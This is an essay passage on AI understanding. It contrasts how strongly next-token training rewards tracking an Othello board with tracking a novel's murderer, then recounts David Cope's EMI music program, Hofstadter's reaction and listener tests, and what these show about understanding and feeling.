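A bigger difference is that the hidden state matters much more often in Othello than in a novel. Suppose that 10 of the 30 empty squares in an Othello position are legal. A model that ignores the board and spreads its probability over all 30 loses $\log_2 3$, or 1.6 bits, on that move, and a similar amount on most others. Per token, this is nearly 50,000 times what a model loses in a novel by not knowing the murderer's name. Next-token training therefore strongly rewards a model for representing the board, and only very weakly for identifying a murderer.

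### Cope's program and Hofstadter's response

Long before these experiments, a music program showed how well a system can perform without any of the understanding that people attribute to it. The composer David Cope began writing the program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), in the 1980s. It cut one composer's scores into short fragments and joined them into new pieces, choosing fragments that continued smoothly from the one before and played a similar role in building or releasing tension. Like a next-token predictor, EMI built music by finding plausible continuations, though it wasn't a neural network trained on log loss.

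In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a program able to write music like Chopin's or Bach's would first have to live in the world and feel its joys and sorrows. He later played a mazurka in the style of Chopin by the program EMI and found it moving. When he presented a Chopin mazurka and one by EMI to an audience at the Eastman School of Music, most listeners took EMI's for the real Chopin. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, one by EMI and one by the music theorist Steve Larson. They took EMI's piece for the Bach and Larson's for the computer's.

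In his essay *Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye—And Doing My Best Not to Flinch*, Hofstadter considered three bleak explanations for EMI's success: that Chopin was shallower than he had thought, that music was, or that the human mind was. He did not conclude that EMI understood music. All three explanations take for granted that the program had no feelings, and concern what its success implies about us.

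The votes are fairly narrow evidence about understanding in the behavioural sense. Listeners judged short pieces by ear, so the votes show little about whether EMI represented musical form. Hofstadter noticed that EMI could take the pattern of repetitions from an existing piece and fill it with other notes, which he called "templagiarism". If a theme returned at the right time in such a piece, that timing would come from the original composer.

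As for experience, EMI shows that a listener's emotion is poor evidence of feeling in whatever wrote the music. The taxi, orbit and Othello experiments have no bearing on experience either, since an accurate street map inside a model is no more a sign of feeling than one inside a car's navigation system. But EMI's success doesn't show that such music can be written without feeling, because every fragment came from a person who may well have needed feeling to write it. The same is true of a language model that moves its readers, since people wrote most of the stories it learned from.
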